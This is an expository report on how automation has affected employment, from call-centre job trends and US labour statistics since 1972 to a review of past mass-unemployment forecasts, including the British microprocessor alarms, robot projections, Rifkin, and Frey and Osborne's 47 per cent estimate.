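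A machine might raise the value of one worker's output from $30 to $40 an hour. If a union negotiates for her, or if another firm nearby would hire her, her employer probably has to share the extra $10. If she has no union and no other offer, the employer can keep all of the gain from the same machine.

Acemoglu and Restrepo give machines a much larger role. In a 2022 study they divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth, and estimated how many of each group's tasks machines had taken over since 1980. Groups that had specialised in routine tasks, in industries that automated quickly, fell behind the others in pay. The loss of tasks to machines accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the change in relative pay between groups. They also tested the effects of declining unions and firms' growing market power, and neither appeared to play a major part.

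The two sides are partly explaining different things. Bivens and Zipperer ask why pay grew slowly for most workers, while Acemoglu and Restrepo ask why some groups fell behind others. A comparison between groups can't detect anything that held everyone's pay down by the same amount, so a general loss of bargaining power could be large without appearing in the 2022 results. But slow wage growth for everyone would not explain why men without a high school diploma did so much worse than graduates. The decline of unions could explain that gap only if those men lost more protection than others did, and Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for that effect and found little.

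The causes also affect each other. An employer who can replace staff with a machine has less reason to give way in a pay dispute, and a weak union is less able to demand retraining when the machine arrives. Separating the effects of technology from those of power is therefore somewhat artificial. Policies to strengthen workers' bargaining power could raise their share of the gains even if machines caused most of the inequality. They would do less for workers whose jobs no longer exist, since a union has little to bargain with once the employer doesn't need its members.

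### Call centres

Call centres are the nearest present-day equivalent of the telephone exchange, with a large, young workforce that does one kind of task. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then stalled or shrank while the other jobs kept growing.

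That last comparison makes a general slump an unlikely cause, though it doesn't prove that chatbots are responsible. Some employers are open about their plans to cut costs with AI. TP, one of the largest call-centre companies, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other measures.

Revelio Labs also traced where people went when they left call centres in the middle-income countries. Only 10.8 per cent of those who moved went into technical support, software and similar jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. Like the older operators, most found other work, but many were worse off.

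Employment in the Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work, seems to contradict the global figures. Quiambao (2026), in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, reports that the industry association counted 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025. The association expects about 1.73 million in 2026 and credits AI with part of the growth. The association has an interest in describing a healthy industry, but an increase of 60,000 is hard to dismiss.

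Both sets of figures could be right. A company that closes a call centre in Ohio and sends the remaining work to Manila reduces the world total but raises the Philippine one. AI may encourage such moves. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when software removes the language barrier. But offshoring can't be the whole explanation, because call centres in middle-income countries as a group have stopped growing too. The two counts also use different sources. Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, and the association relies on its own industry's figures.

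The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) adds that the Philippine increase is a net gain, which may hide jobs lost to AI, and that firms might have hired more without AI. The wider Philippine outsourcing industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, which would now require growth of 9.6 per cent a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, which requires growth of about 4 per cent a year. The industry may have lowered its target only because the original plan was too optimistic, and proposed American restrictions on sending call-centre work abroad could also discourage hiring.

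### Speed, age and other employers

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) dates the invention of mechanical switching to the 1880s, and AT&T replaced its last manual exchanges almost a century later. A slow national change can still be sudden for the people in one town, as it was for the women of Lawrence in December 1924, although they had warning. Up to 40 per cent of operators left voluntarily each year, and at that rate a company that stopped replacing them would lose 78 per cent of its staff in three years. AT&T's engineers expected dial service to eliminate up to 80 per cent of operators in large cities, so normal departures could in principle have achieved nearly all of the reduction.

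The telephone operators who left each year were mostly young or recently hired, so those who remained were the women who had made a career of the job and had the most to lose. Older operators were also more likely than other women to move away after a cutover to automatic switching, which suggests that they couldn't find comparable work nearby. The change did little lasting damage to younger women where other employers were hiring, as in towns with growing offices. In towns that depended on factories, or where the Depression had closed businesses, displaced operators had far fewer places to apply.

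The harm can fall on either older or younger workers. American telephone companies dismissed experienced women, while the next generation found other jobs. German manufacturers kept their experienced workers but stopped hiring new ones, which harmed people who had never held the job and whom no study of layoffs would count. Call centres may follow the German pattern. The Straits Times warns that if AI takes over the simple calls on which recruits learn the work, employers will want experienced staff while training fewer of them. It recommends paid apprenticeships so that recruits can still gain that experience.

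## What happened to total employment after 1972

American employment has almost doubled since 1972, growing slightly faster than the adult population. National totals can be used to test the claim that computers would reduce the amount of paid work in the whole economy, but they can grow even when telephone operators, typists and bank tellers lose jobs.

| United States | 1972 | 2000 | November 2026 |
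|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 82.2 million | 136.9 million | 163.6 million |
| Unemployment rate | 5.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Share of adults (16 and over) with a job | 57.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | 69.5% | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| Manufacturing jobs | 17.7 million | 17.3 million | 12.7 million |

Most figures for 1972 and 2000 are annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. The shares for ages 25 to 54 in those years come from *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, a series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. The November unemployment rate and the share for all adults come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The November counts of workers and factory jobs are October's official totals, adjusted by the November changes that Rainey (2026)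 reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

If only 57 per cent of adults had jobs today, as in 1972, about 6.5 million fewer people would be working. The counts are inexact because the Bureau adopts new population estimates every January without revising earlier years. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by a million in the past year. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, uses an experimental series that corrects for the new estimates and finds that the labour force grew by 337,000. Errors of this size are very small compared with a doubling of employment, and they affect the ratios much less than the counts.

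### Recessions, women, ageing and trade

Unemployment rose in recessions and fell afterwards. Its annual average reached 8.5 per cent in 1975, 9.7 in 1982, 9.6 in 2010 and 8.1 in 2020. If machines were steadily removing work, the lowest rate in each boom should have been higher than in the one before. That happened at first, as the low rose from 3.5 per cent in 1969 to 4.9 in 1973 and 5.8 in 1979. But in later booms unemployment fell to 5.3 per cent in 1989, 4.0 in 2000, 4.6 in 2007 and 3.6 in 2023, while computers spread from large offices to nearly every workplace.

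A low unemployment rate can hide people who have given up looking for work, as the Ad Hoc Committee complained in 1964. Gould notes in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment fell in November 2026 because workers left the labour force, while the employment-to-population ratio stayed the same. But there are too few of these hidden people to change the overall picture. In October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.1 million unemployed people (*The Employment Situation*, 2026). Another 6.0 million wanted a job but were not looking or not available, and 4.8 million worked part time because they could not get full-time hours. The Bureau's broadest measure of unemployment, which includes these part-timers and people who had looked for work within the past year, was 7.9 per cent.

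Women account for the rise in the employment ratio between 1972 and 2000. The share of adult women with jobs rose from about 41 to 57.5 per cent, while the share of men fell from about 75 to 71.9 per cent. Smaller families, longer education, laws against sex discrimination and the growth of office and service work all helped bring more women into work. The American labour force grew by 55 million people over those 28 years, yet unemployment was lower at the end than at the start, which is evidence against a shortage of work.

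Ageing is enough to explain the fall in the ratio since 2000, which might otherwise support the pessimists. People aged 55 and over made up about 27 per cent of adults in 2000 and 38 per cent by March 2026. In 2000, about 32 per cent of them had jobs, compared with 77 per cent of younger adults. If both groups had kept those employment rates, the change in their shares of the population would have lowered the ratio by about five percentage points, which matches the fall from 64.4 to 59.3.

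Older people became more likely to work, while teenagers became much less likely to. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the employment-population ratio for older people at 36.0 per cent in March 2026. The ratio for teenagers fell from 45.4 per cent in 2000, according to the official table *Employment-population ratios for selected demographic groups, annual averages, 1948-2000*, to 30.8 per cent in March 2026. Many teenagers now stay in education for longer and don't take a job alongside it. Most of these effects don't apply to people aged 25 to 54, whose ratio is less than a percentage point below its 2000 level.

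Manufacturing did lose jobs, but the losses did not follow the spread of computers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Total U.S. manufacturing employment, 1970–2013* shows 17.7 million factory jobs in 1972, a peak of 19.4 million in 1979 and 17.3 million in 2000. Factories employed almost as many people in 2000 as in 1972, although they had installed computers and robots throughout those years and more than doubled their output. Manufacturing's share of employment fell much further. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs covered by unemployment insurance, it dropped from 32.8 per cent in 1972 to 18.3 per cent in 1997, while the share of services rose from 18.3 to 33.0 per cent.

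Then factories lost 5.8 million jobs in ten years. *Nonfarm Employment by Industry from the Current Employment Statistics Survey* shows that 3.4 million of these had gone by 2007, before the financial crisis. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three colleagues later estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. Their estimate includes jobs outside manufacturing, so trade can't account for all the lost factory jobs, and automation probably explains part of the rest. Factory employment has since recovered slightly. Rainey credits investment in AI for some of the recent growth.

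### Men aged 25 to 54

The share of men aged 25 to 54 with a job fell from about 92 per cent in 1972 to 86.2 per cent in March 2026, a long decline that the stable ratio for the whole age group does not show. For women the share rose from just under half to 75.4 per cent. If men of these ages were employed at the 1972 rate, nearly four million more of them would be working today. Women's gain amounts to about 17 million jobs, which more than offsets the men's decline in the totals but does not help former machine operators who are out of work and live alone.

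In 2016 the President's Council of Economic Advisers examined the decline and found that 97 per cent of men in this age group with no more than a high school education were working or looking for work in 1964, but only 83 per cent in 2015. Among college graduates the share fell from 98 to 94 per cent. Some economists think the men withdrew by choice, because they could live on disability benefits or a partner's earnings, but the Council thought this explained little of the decline. Fewer than a quarter of the men outside the labour force had a working wife, and the share of men receiving disability insurance had grown by only about two percentage points since 1967.

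Wages are another reason to doubt that choice was the main cause. If less educated men had simply become less willing to work, employers would have had to pay more to hire them. Instead, their wages fell relative to those of graduates, which suggests that employers wanted fewer of them. Pessimists would expect this if computers replaced routine work, but losing factory jobs to imports would have the same effect. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reviewed the research on American employment after 1999 and judged trade with China to be the largest identifiable cause of the decline in employment within age groups, with robots second.

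Two facts suggest that machines do not explain the whole decline. Men's participation has fallen further in the United States than in most other rich countries, which use much the same technology. The decline also partly reversed during years of rapid progress in software, when the share of men aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from about 81 per cent in 2010, after the financial crisis, to 86 per cent. Prison records, poor health and opioid addiction also keep some men out of work, though these problems are more common in places that have lost their main employer.

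### Unemployment in Europe in the 1980s

Western Europe came closer than the United States to what the pessimists had predicted. Unemployment in the European Community was about 3 per cent in the early 1970s and above 10 per cent by the mid-1980s. In Spain it passed 20 per cent. American unemployment also rose in the early 1980s but was back to 5.3 per cent by 1989, while Europe's stayed high for most of the following decade. Factories and offices were adopting microprocessors at the time, and many Europeans blamed the new technology for unemployment.

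Japan's experience is hard to reconcile with the view that machines were displacing European workers unusually fast. Japanese factories installed more industrial robots in the 1980s than those of any other country, yet Japanese unemployment stayed below 3 per cent. Unusually fast displacement in Europe should also have made output per hour there grow unusually fast, but its growth roughly halved after 1973.

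Most economists instead attribute the initial rise in unemployment to the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979 and the high interest rates that governments used to bring down inflation. These shocks explain less well why unemployment stayed high. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers argued in 1986 that a long slump can itself keep unemployment high, because people who have been out of work for years lose skills and contacts, and unions bargain for the members who still have jobs. Other economists blamed generous benefits and laws that made dismissal expensive. But Europe had many of these rules in the 1960s, when unemployment was low, so Blanchard and Justin Wolfers later argued that the rules mattered mainly because they prolonged the effect of the shocks.

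In 1994 Paul Krugman suggested that computers and other changes had reduced the demand for less skilled workers in both America and Europe. In America their pay fell, while in Europe minimum wages and union agreements held pay up and employers hired fewer people. On this account, computers could have harmed American workers even when unemployment was low.

David Card, Francis Kramarz and Thomas Lemieux tested this idea by comparing the United States, Canada and France in the 1980s. Pay for less skilled workers fell sharply in the United States and held up in France, as Krugman's account requires. But the employment of less skilled workers, relative to skilled workers, did not fall more in France than in the United States. Krugman's explanation may still apply to some groups and countries, but it seems unable to explain most of Europe's unemployment. By 2024 the unemployment rate in the European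 Union was about 6 per cent, although firms used far more computers than in 1985.

### Labour's share of income

The decline in the labour share is harder to dismiss, since it has lasted for more than two decades and low unemployment has not reversed it. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in 2014 that the share had fallen in most countries since about 1980. They attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper equipment, especially computers, which led firms to replace labour with capital. This explanation holds only if firms can switch so easily that they spend more on equipment in total when its price drops. Most other estimates suggest that firms can't switch that easily.

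Autor and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2020. They found that the typical American firm still paid workers much the same share of its income, but sales had moved to a few very productive firms, which need little labour for each dollar they earn. Computers may have helped these firms grow by giving them an advantage over rivals, rather than by replacing their staff. Other researchers point to weaker unions or offshoring.

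Part of the decline in labor's share of income may not be real. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her shop, and statisticians have to guess how to divide it. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in 2013 that the method of dividing it accounted for about a third of the published American decline. The rest is large, and it fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that new tasks for people have recently appeared too slowly to replace those lost to automation.

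### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Total work also depends on how many hours people work, and Keynes expected them to choose far fewer by 2030. His income forecast has been accurate so far, with American output per head now about seven times its 1929 level, near the top of his range of four to eight.

Working hours have fallen much less than Keynes forecast. The average week in American manufacturing was about 42 hours in 1930 and 40.5 in October 2026. All private employees, including part-timers, averaged 34.4 hours that October, more than twice what he predicted. Germans work some of the shortest hours in the rich world, but they still averaged about 1,340 hours in 2023, or 26 a week with holidays averaged in.

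People took much of their extra leisure as longer education and retirement, which figures for weekly hours leave out. Averaged over all adults, including those without jobs, paid work in the United States is roughly 20 hours a week, compared with about 21 in 1972. This estimate is rough because it uses the hours of private-sector workers below management, and the data count a person with two jobs twice. But it accounts for both jobs and hours, and by this measure the amount of paid work per adult has hardly changed after half a century of computing.

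A shortage of work doesn't explain most part-time employment either. In October 2026, 22.7 million Americans worked part time for reasons such as study, family or partial retirement, nearly five times the number who wanted full-time hours but couldn't get them. Keynes seems to have underestimated how much people would want the goods and services that extra hours of work could buy.

### How much employment there would have been without computers

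The employment totals rule out mass job loss so far. They cannot show how many people would have jobs if computers had never spread, because every rich country adopted them in the same decades, leaving none for comparison. Without computers, employment might be higher because more clerks and typists would still have work, or lower because there would be no software industry and none of the spending that cheaper goods made possible.

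Quite a large loss of jobs to computers could go unnoticed in the employment figures. If computers had eliminated two million jobs in the United States by 2026, they would have lowered the share of all adults in work from about 60.0 per cent to 59.3. Ageing has changed that share by seven times as much since 2000. Economic policy also obscures the effect of machines. When unemployment rises, central banks usually cut interest rates to encourage spending, whether the cause is a new machine or a fall in house prices. If they succeed, the unemployment rate barely changes, and the displaced workers' losses appear in their pay and in the kinds of jobs they can get.

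## Forecasts of mass job loss since 1972, and what happened

Forecasts of mass job loss from machines returned with cheap microprocessors in 1978, industrial robots around 1980, office computer networks in the 1990s and machine learning in the 2010s. Nearly all the forecasts of overall unemployment that included a number and a date were wrong. Some forecasts were right about a particular occupation, such as typesetting, while total employment kept growing. Others can't be checked because they had no date or described jobs only as "vulnerable".

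### The microprocessor alarm in Britain

Microprocessors put the central circuits of a computer on one chip, which made computing cheap enough for small machines and ordinary offices. Alarm over jobs was strongest in Britain, where ASTMS, a union for technical and managerial staff, printed a poster warning that "one chip can replace 800 white collars". *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada* (Zeman, 1979), a review of the international debate for the Canadian government, included the slogan at the front.

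In May 1978 the union's research department predicted that five million Britons would be unemployed by the mid-1990s, even if the government did everything it could to expand the economy. In a 1979 pamphlet, the socialist writer Chris Harman quotes this prediction from a *Guardian* report. He also quotes a spokesman for the television programme *TV Eye*, who said it was a definite possibility that three to four million people would be unemployed "as a direct result of microtechnology".

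Clive Jenkins, the union's leader, and his colleague Barrie Sherman moved the date forward in their book *The Collapse of Work* (1979), which forecast five million unemployed by 1990. Zeman also gives their forecast as a rate of 25 per cent, but a quarter of the British labour force was more than six million people. Jenkins and Sherman argued mainly that workers displaced in the past had found jobs in a growing economy, and that no such growth was now in prospect. Hardcastle, a socialist critic writing the same year, replied that they had to identify something new that changed how capitalism worked. Jenkins and Sherman had instead cited unemployment at the time, 1.5 million in Britain and 6 million in the European Community. Few employers had yet installed microprocessors, so those figures were poor evidence of how the chips would affect jobs.

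Jenkins and Sherman thought Britain could cope through compulsory planning agreements with companies and a social contract, perhaps an international one. Paterson (1979), in *Chippy*, a review for *The Spectator*, found their vision "no longer apocalyptic".

Other British forecasters were nearly as gloomy. Iann Barron and Ray Curnow wrote a confidential report for the government, and a newspaper account of it, quoted by Harman, mentions unemployment of 10 to 15 per cent. Their 1979 book predicted 16 per cent by 1990. Tom Stonier predicted that within 30 years at most a tenth of the population would have a job in the present sense of the word. Economists at the University of Warwick had forecast 10 per cent unemployment by 1982. The table compares these predictions, most of which Zeman collected, with the official British figures.

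| Forecast | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick | 10% unemployed | 1982 | nearly 11% |
| Barron and Curnow | 16% unemployed | 1990 | about 7% |
| Jenkins and Sherman | 5 million unemployed | 1990 | about 2 million |
| ASTMS research department | 5 million unemployed | mid-1990s | about 2.4 million |
| Stonier | at most 10% of the population employed | 2009 | about 47% |

The Warwick forecast came true, and by the mid-1980s unemployment had passed three million, the lower end of *TV Eye*'s range. But the timing does not fit the explanation that computers caused the job losses. Unemployment roughly doubled between 1979 and 1982, when high interest rates and an expensive pound were closing factories and most offices still used typewriters. It fell by about a third between its peak and 1990, just as computers were spreading through offices.

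The government's own advisers were less pessimistic. In June 1978 the Prime Minister asked the Central Policy Review Staff, a think-tank inside the Cabinet Office, to coordinate work on the social and employment effects of microelectronics. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, it had delivered a report by December. Zeman ranked 41 documents from most pessimistic to most optimistic, with *The Collapse of Work* first and the think-tank's paper 28th.

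That December Dafydd Wigley, a Welsh member of Parliament, asked how many jobs microprocessors would destroy and create by 1985 and 1990. According to Hansard, John Golding, a junior employment minister, replied that detailed figures for overall losses and gains were not possible. His answer has held up better than most of the figures in the table, though it must have sounded evasive at the time.

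### France, Germany and Canada

Simon Nora and Alain Minc, two French officials, predicted in a 1978 report to their president that 30 per cent of employees in banking and insurance would be redundant within ten years. To show why this figure should be distrusted, two critics, Carré and La Moigne, applied it to all 12 million service workers they expected France to have by 1985. The result was nearly four million more people out of work, on top of the existing 1.4 million. The official French statistical institute's most pessimistic projection, which allowed for a second wave of automation, was 2.7 million unemployed in 1985. The actual number was about 2.4 million. Employment in banking and insurance grew for several more years and then levelled off, with nothing close to a 30 per cent loss by 1988.

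Case studies presented at a French conference in 1979 had already shown that employment in banking, insurance and accounting grew between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, though only about half as fast as the volume of work. The researchers had expected to find that computers had reduced employment. According to Zeman, Swedish forecasters also predicted job losses in offices, but the number of office workers kept rising.

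In West Germany, the engineering company Siemens (1976) estimated in an unpublished study that 40 per cent of office work could be eliminated. Like later estimates of exposure, this was not a forecast of job losses. Researchers working for the government in Bonn did forecast employment, and expected barely more jobs in 1990 than in 1977, but West Germany added more than two million over those years.

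Zeman asked whether Canada would have 2.5 million unemployed by 1990, but he did not forecast it. He got the figure by scaling Jenkins and Sherman's five million to Canada's population, though the populations of the time give a figure closer to 2.2 million. Canada had about 1.2 million unemployed in 1990. Zeman thought the whole debate had a weak factual base and that you could usually predict a writer's conclusion from their employer, with union writers stressing job losses and writers close to management playing them down. The survey *Technology and Employment* similarly says that many of the microprocessor forecasts, which ranged from an economic boom to lasting mass unemployment, rested on a limited analysis of the technology, the economy and the population.

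### The official reviews of 1982

The Stanford economist Paul David summed up a meeting held in Paris in October 1981 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In *Microelectronics and the Macroeconomic Outlook*, David (1982) reports that three consultants had reviewed the findings of national commissions. They foresaw no serious gap between the total supply of labour and demand for it, but they expected some unemployment to persist because workers would lack the new skills.

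David doubted that the technology itself explained the alarm. He saw few signs that it was spreading faster or saving more labour than before, and no convincing evidence that it had caused the rise in unemployment during the 1970s. He recalled that around 1960 Americans had worried a great deal about automation and Europeans hardly at all. European factories were almost as automated, but Europe had nearly full employment. By 1981 it no longer did, and Europeans had begun to worry about automation too.

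In May 1982 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a staff study titled *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment*. GAO staff concluded that automation was displacing workers in the short run and that its long-run effect on total unemployment was unknown. They identified more than 1,500 documents on the subject and reviewed over 100 publications in detail, but found no comprehensive figures for the jobs that automation had destroyed, changed or created. Most of the available counts covered a single company or occupation and didn't separate the effect of machines from that of imports or a recession.

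The study also reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 23 to 31 per cent more jobs in 1990 than in 1978, assuming unemployment of 4 to 6 per cent. Employment grew by 24 per cent, and unemployment averaged 5.6 per cent in 1990. This success is easy to overlook because people rarely remember forecasts that things will go on much as before.

The Bureau's forecasts for occupations were less reliable. It named 33 occupations, employing about eight million people in 1978, in which automation would hold back employment, but expected 22 of them to grow anyway. For example, it thought the number of cashiers would rise by half despite computerised checkouts. It forecast that the number of postal clerks would fall by 19 per cent by 1990 because of automatic sorting and electronic mail. But Americans posted far more letters in the 1980s, and the Postal Service's permanent staff grew from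 about 660,000 to 760,000.

The Bureau correctly included printing compositors, who set type, on its list of declining occupations. GAO reports that about 1,000 typesetters in New York City lost their jobs to computerised equipment in the late 1970s. Some retired, and more than 600 had to look for other work. Researchers who contacted 44 of the unemployed found that many either took menial jobs or never returned to work. The main federal training programme was for poor and long-term unemployed people, so skilled workers who had earned at least $20,000 often didn't qualify.

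### Robots by 1990

That September, the Bureau's journal, the *Monthly Labor Review*, published a more confident assessment, *The future of work* by Levitan and Johnson. They quoted Jenkins and Sherman's statement that it was "impossible to overdramatize the forthcoming crisis" and then argued that the change would be gradual. Most of the forecasts they reviewed concerned industrial robots, which had become far more adaptable since microprocessors made them easy to reprogram. A car maker could already run a robot for $6 an hour, compared with $20 for a skilled worker's pay and benefits.

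A study at Carnegie-Mellon University estimated that existing robots could do nearly seven million factory jobs, a third of all manufacturing employment. It also projected that replacing every machine operator in four large industries, including car making, would be technically possible some time after 1990. Levitan and Johnson objected that such estimates do not predict how fast firms will buy the robots. They cited a calculation by Joseph Engelberger, president of the largest American robot maker, that replacing just 5 per cent of blue-collar workers in the Western industrial countries would take $3 billion of investment in each of the next 40 years.

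They also reported a 1980 survey in which manufacturing engineers predicted that robots would replace 20 per cent of existing car industry jobs by 1985. That would have been about 160,000 jobs. American companies had only around 20,000 robots in all industries by then, so each would have had to replace eight car workers. The car industry employed about 790,000 people in 1980, a recession year, and about 880,000 in 1985.

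The United Auto Workers expected to lose a fifth of its members by 1990 and lost considerably more. Robots took over much of the welding and painting, but the union also lost members because of competition from imported cars and from new Japanese-owned plants in the United States that it failed to organise. The membership figures alone would therefore overstate the effect of robots.

Even the cautious forecasts were too high. Robotics International, a professional association, polled 100 makers and users of robots and concluded that robots would replace 440,000 workers by 1990, rather than the million that others had suggested. H. Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt of the W.E. Upjohn Institute, an employment research group in Michigan, thought talk of a robot revolution was greatly exaggerated. In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983), they forecast 50,000 to 100,000 robots in the United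 States by 1990. They based this on the jobs robots could do, such as spot welding and spray painting, and on how quickly firms usually adopt new equipment. They expected each robot to eliminate two jobs, for a total of 100,000 to 200,000, and expected 32,000 to 64,000 new jobs in making, programming and repairing robots.

By 1990 the United States had roughly 40,000 robots. If each replaced two workers, they had replaced about 80,000 in total, less than a fifth of what robot makers and users had expected. The Hunts correctly predicted that the effect would be small and limited to a few occupations, especially welders and painters in car plants. They had set out to correct exaggerated forecasts, but they also overestimated the number of robots. American factories employed about 17.7 million people in 1990, slightly more than in 1982.

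### Rifkin's 90 million vulnerable jobs

In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology and society, argued that displaced farm workers had found jobs in factories, and displaced factory workers had found jobs in services. Now, he wrote, computers were entering all three sectors at the same time. The only growing sector he saw was knowledge work, which he thought would employ a small elite. He wrote that as many as 90 million of 124 million American jobs were potentially vulnerable to replacement by machines. He proposed a shorter working week and public support for voluntary and community work.

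American employment grew by 12 million in the five years after Rifkin's forecast and is now close to 164 million. Employment figures can't refute the forecast as he worded it, though, because he gave no date beyond "the years ahead" and a job can be vulnerable for decades without disappearing. His argument that no sector would absorb displaced workers is easier to judge, and so far it has been wrong. Health care, education, restaurants and business services have all added millions of jobs since 1995.

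In his book, Rifkin cited an estimate by Andersen Consulting that reorganisation around computers would eliminate 30 to 40 per cent of the jobs in American banks and savings institutions within seven years, or nearly 700,000 jobs. Those institutions employed about 1.7 million people in both 1995 and 2002. The experience of bank tellers helps to explain why employment did not fall, since banks opened more branches as branches became cheaper to run.

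A single ambiguous word can also make a claim too vague. Zeman reports that an SRI researcher named Rosen expected no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the American population to work in manufacturing by 2000. Factory workers that year were 6 per cent of the population but about 12 per cent of the labour force, so the forecast was right if Rosen meant the whole population and wrong if he meant working people. The title of the cited item suggests he meant working people. If he meant the whole population, the forecast was already true when he made it, because the figure in 1979 was under 9 per cent.

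### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 per cent

The best-known estimate of the 2010s came from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne at the University of Oxford. *The Future of Employment* (2013) put 47 per cent of American employment in occupations at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne argued that computers were no longer confined to routine tasks, because a program with enough data could learn patterns that nobody could write down as rules. In their view, almost any task could be automated unless it ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

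They began with an American government database that describes 903 occupations, and merged its entries into 702 that matched the official employment statistics. At an Oxford workshop, they and a group of machine learning researchers then labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They read each description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the job's tasks, given large amounts of data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought every task could be automated, and a 0 otherwise.

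To extend the labels to the other 632, they used nine ratings from the database that correspond to the bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

Each occupation thus becomes a point in a nine-dimensional space. A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier gives each point a score *f*, based mainly on the labels of the points near it. The probability that the occupation is computerisable is then 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 0.85 gives 70 per cent. An occupation unlike any of the 70 examples gets a probability close to 50 per cent, because there are no labelled points near it.

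Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and predicting the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had labelled not automatable, the classifier gave the automatable one the higher probability about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that their judgements were consistent with the nine ratings, but not that they were correct, because the test compares the classifier only with the same people's opinions.

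Finally, they counted the jobs in each range and found that occupations with a probability above 70 per cent employed 47 per cent of American workers, those between 30 and 70 per cent employed 19 per cent, and the rest employed 33 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. In the paper's ranking, drivers of heavy trucks have a probability of 79 per cent and drivers of light delivery trucks 69 per cent, so the 47 per cent includes only the heavy truck drivers.

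Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, equipment prices, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs, and asked what would be technically possible "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Yet they also described the probabilities as a rough timeline and said that most transport, office and production workers were "likely to be substituted by computer capital". Readers who took 47 per cent as a forecast of job losses were wrong, but the wording somewhat encouraged that reading. Even specialists made the mistake. A 2021 re-analysis of the estimate opens with the claim that Frey and Osborne expected algorithms to automate half of American employment within 20 years.

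Some of the technology they cited also did worse than expected. They predicted that robot sales would grow faster as factories and service firms adopted cheap general-purpose models such as Baxter, a $22,000 robot that workers could teach by moving its arms. Baxter's maker closed in 2018. They also cited IBM's Watson computer, which was being used for cancer diagnosis and treatment plans, but hospitals found its advice unreliable, and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022.

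The estimate concerns feasibility, so later employment figures can't refute it, but they can show how well feasibility predicts job losses. The table gives Frey and Osborne's probabilities for five large or well-known occupations and rounded job counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupation | Probability | Jobs, May 2013 | Jobs, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 240,000 | 80,000 |
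| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% | 1.6 million | 1.5 million |
| Cashiers | 97% | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Retail salespeople | 92% | 4.5 million | 3.7 million |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |

Telemarketing did collapse, though call blocking and foreign call centres contributed. Shops cut sales staff largely because of competition from online retailers, whose growth created work in warehouses and delivery. Bookkeeping, which had one of the highest probabilities in the study, shrank by about 6 per cent. Truck driving, which the 2013 ranking also put at high risk, remained a reasonable choice of career.

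### Why other researchers got 9 per cent

Researchers soon applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to other countries and estimated that 35 per cent of jobs in Finland and 59 per cent in Germany were at risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks can do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople the figure is 4 per cent.

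Arntz and her colleagues used an OECD survey that asks individual workers what they do. They matched each American in the survey with the probabilities of automation for that person's kind of occupation, and estimated how the probability varied with the worker's tasks, education and other characteristics. Jobs that involved a lot of cooperating with others or influencing them had lower probabilities, while those that involved a lot of selling or working with the hands had higher ones. They then used these estimates to predict a probability for every worker in 21 countries. Only 9 per cent of Americans had a probability of 70 per cent or more. Across the countries, that share ranged from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria.

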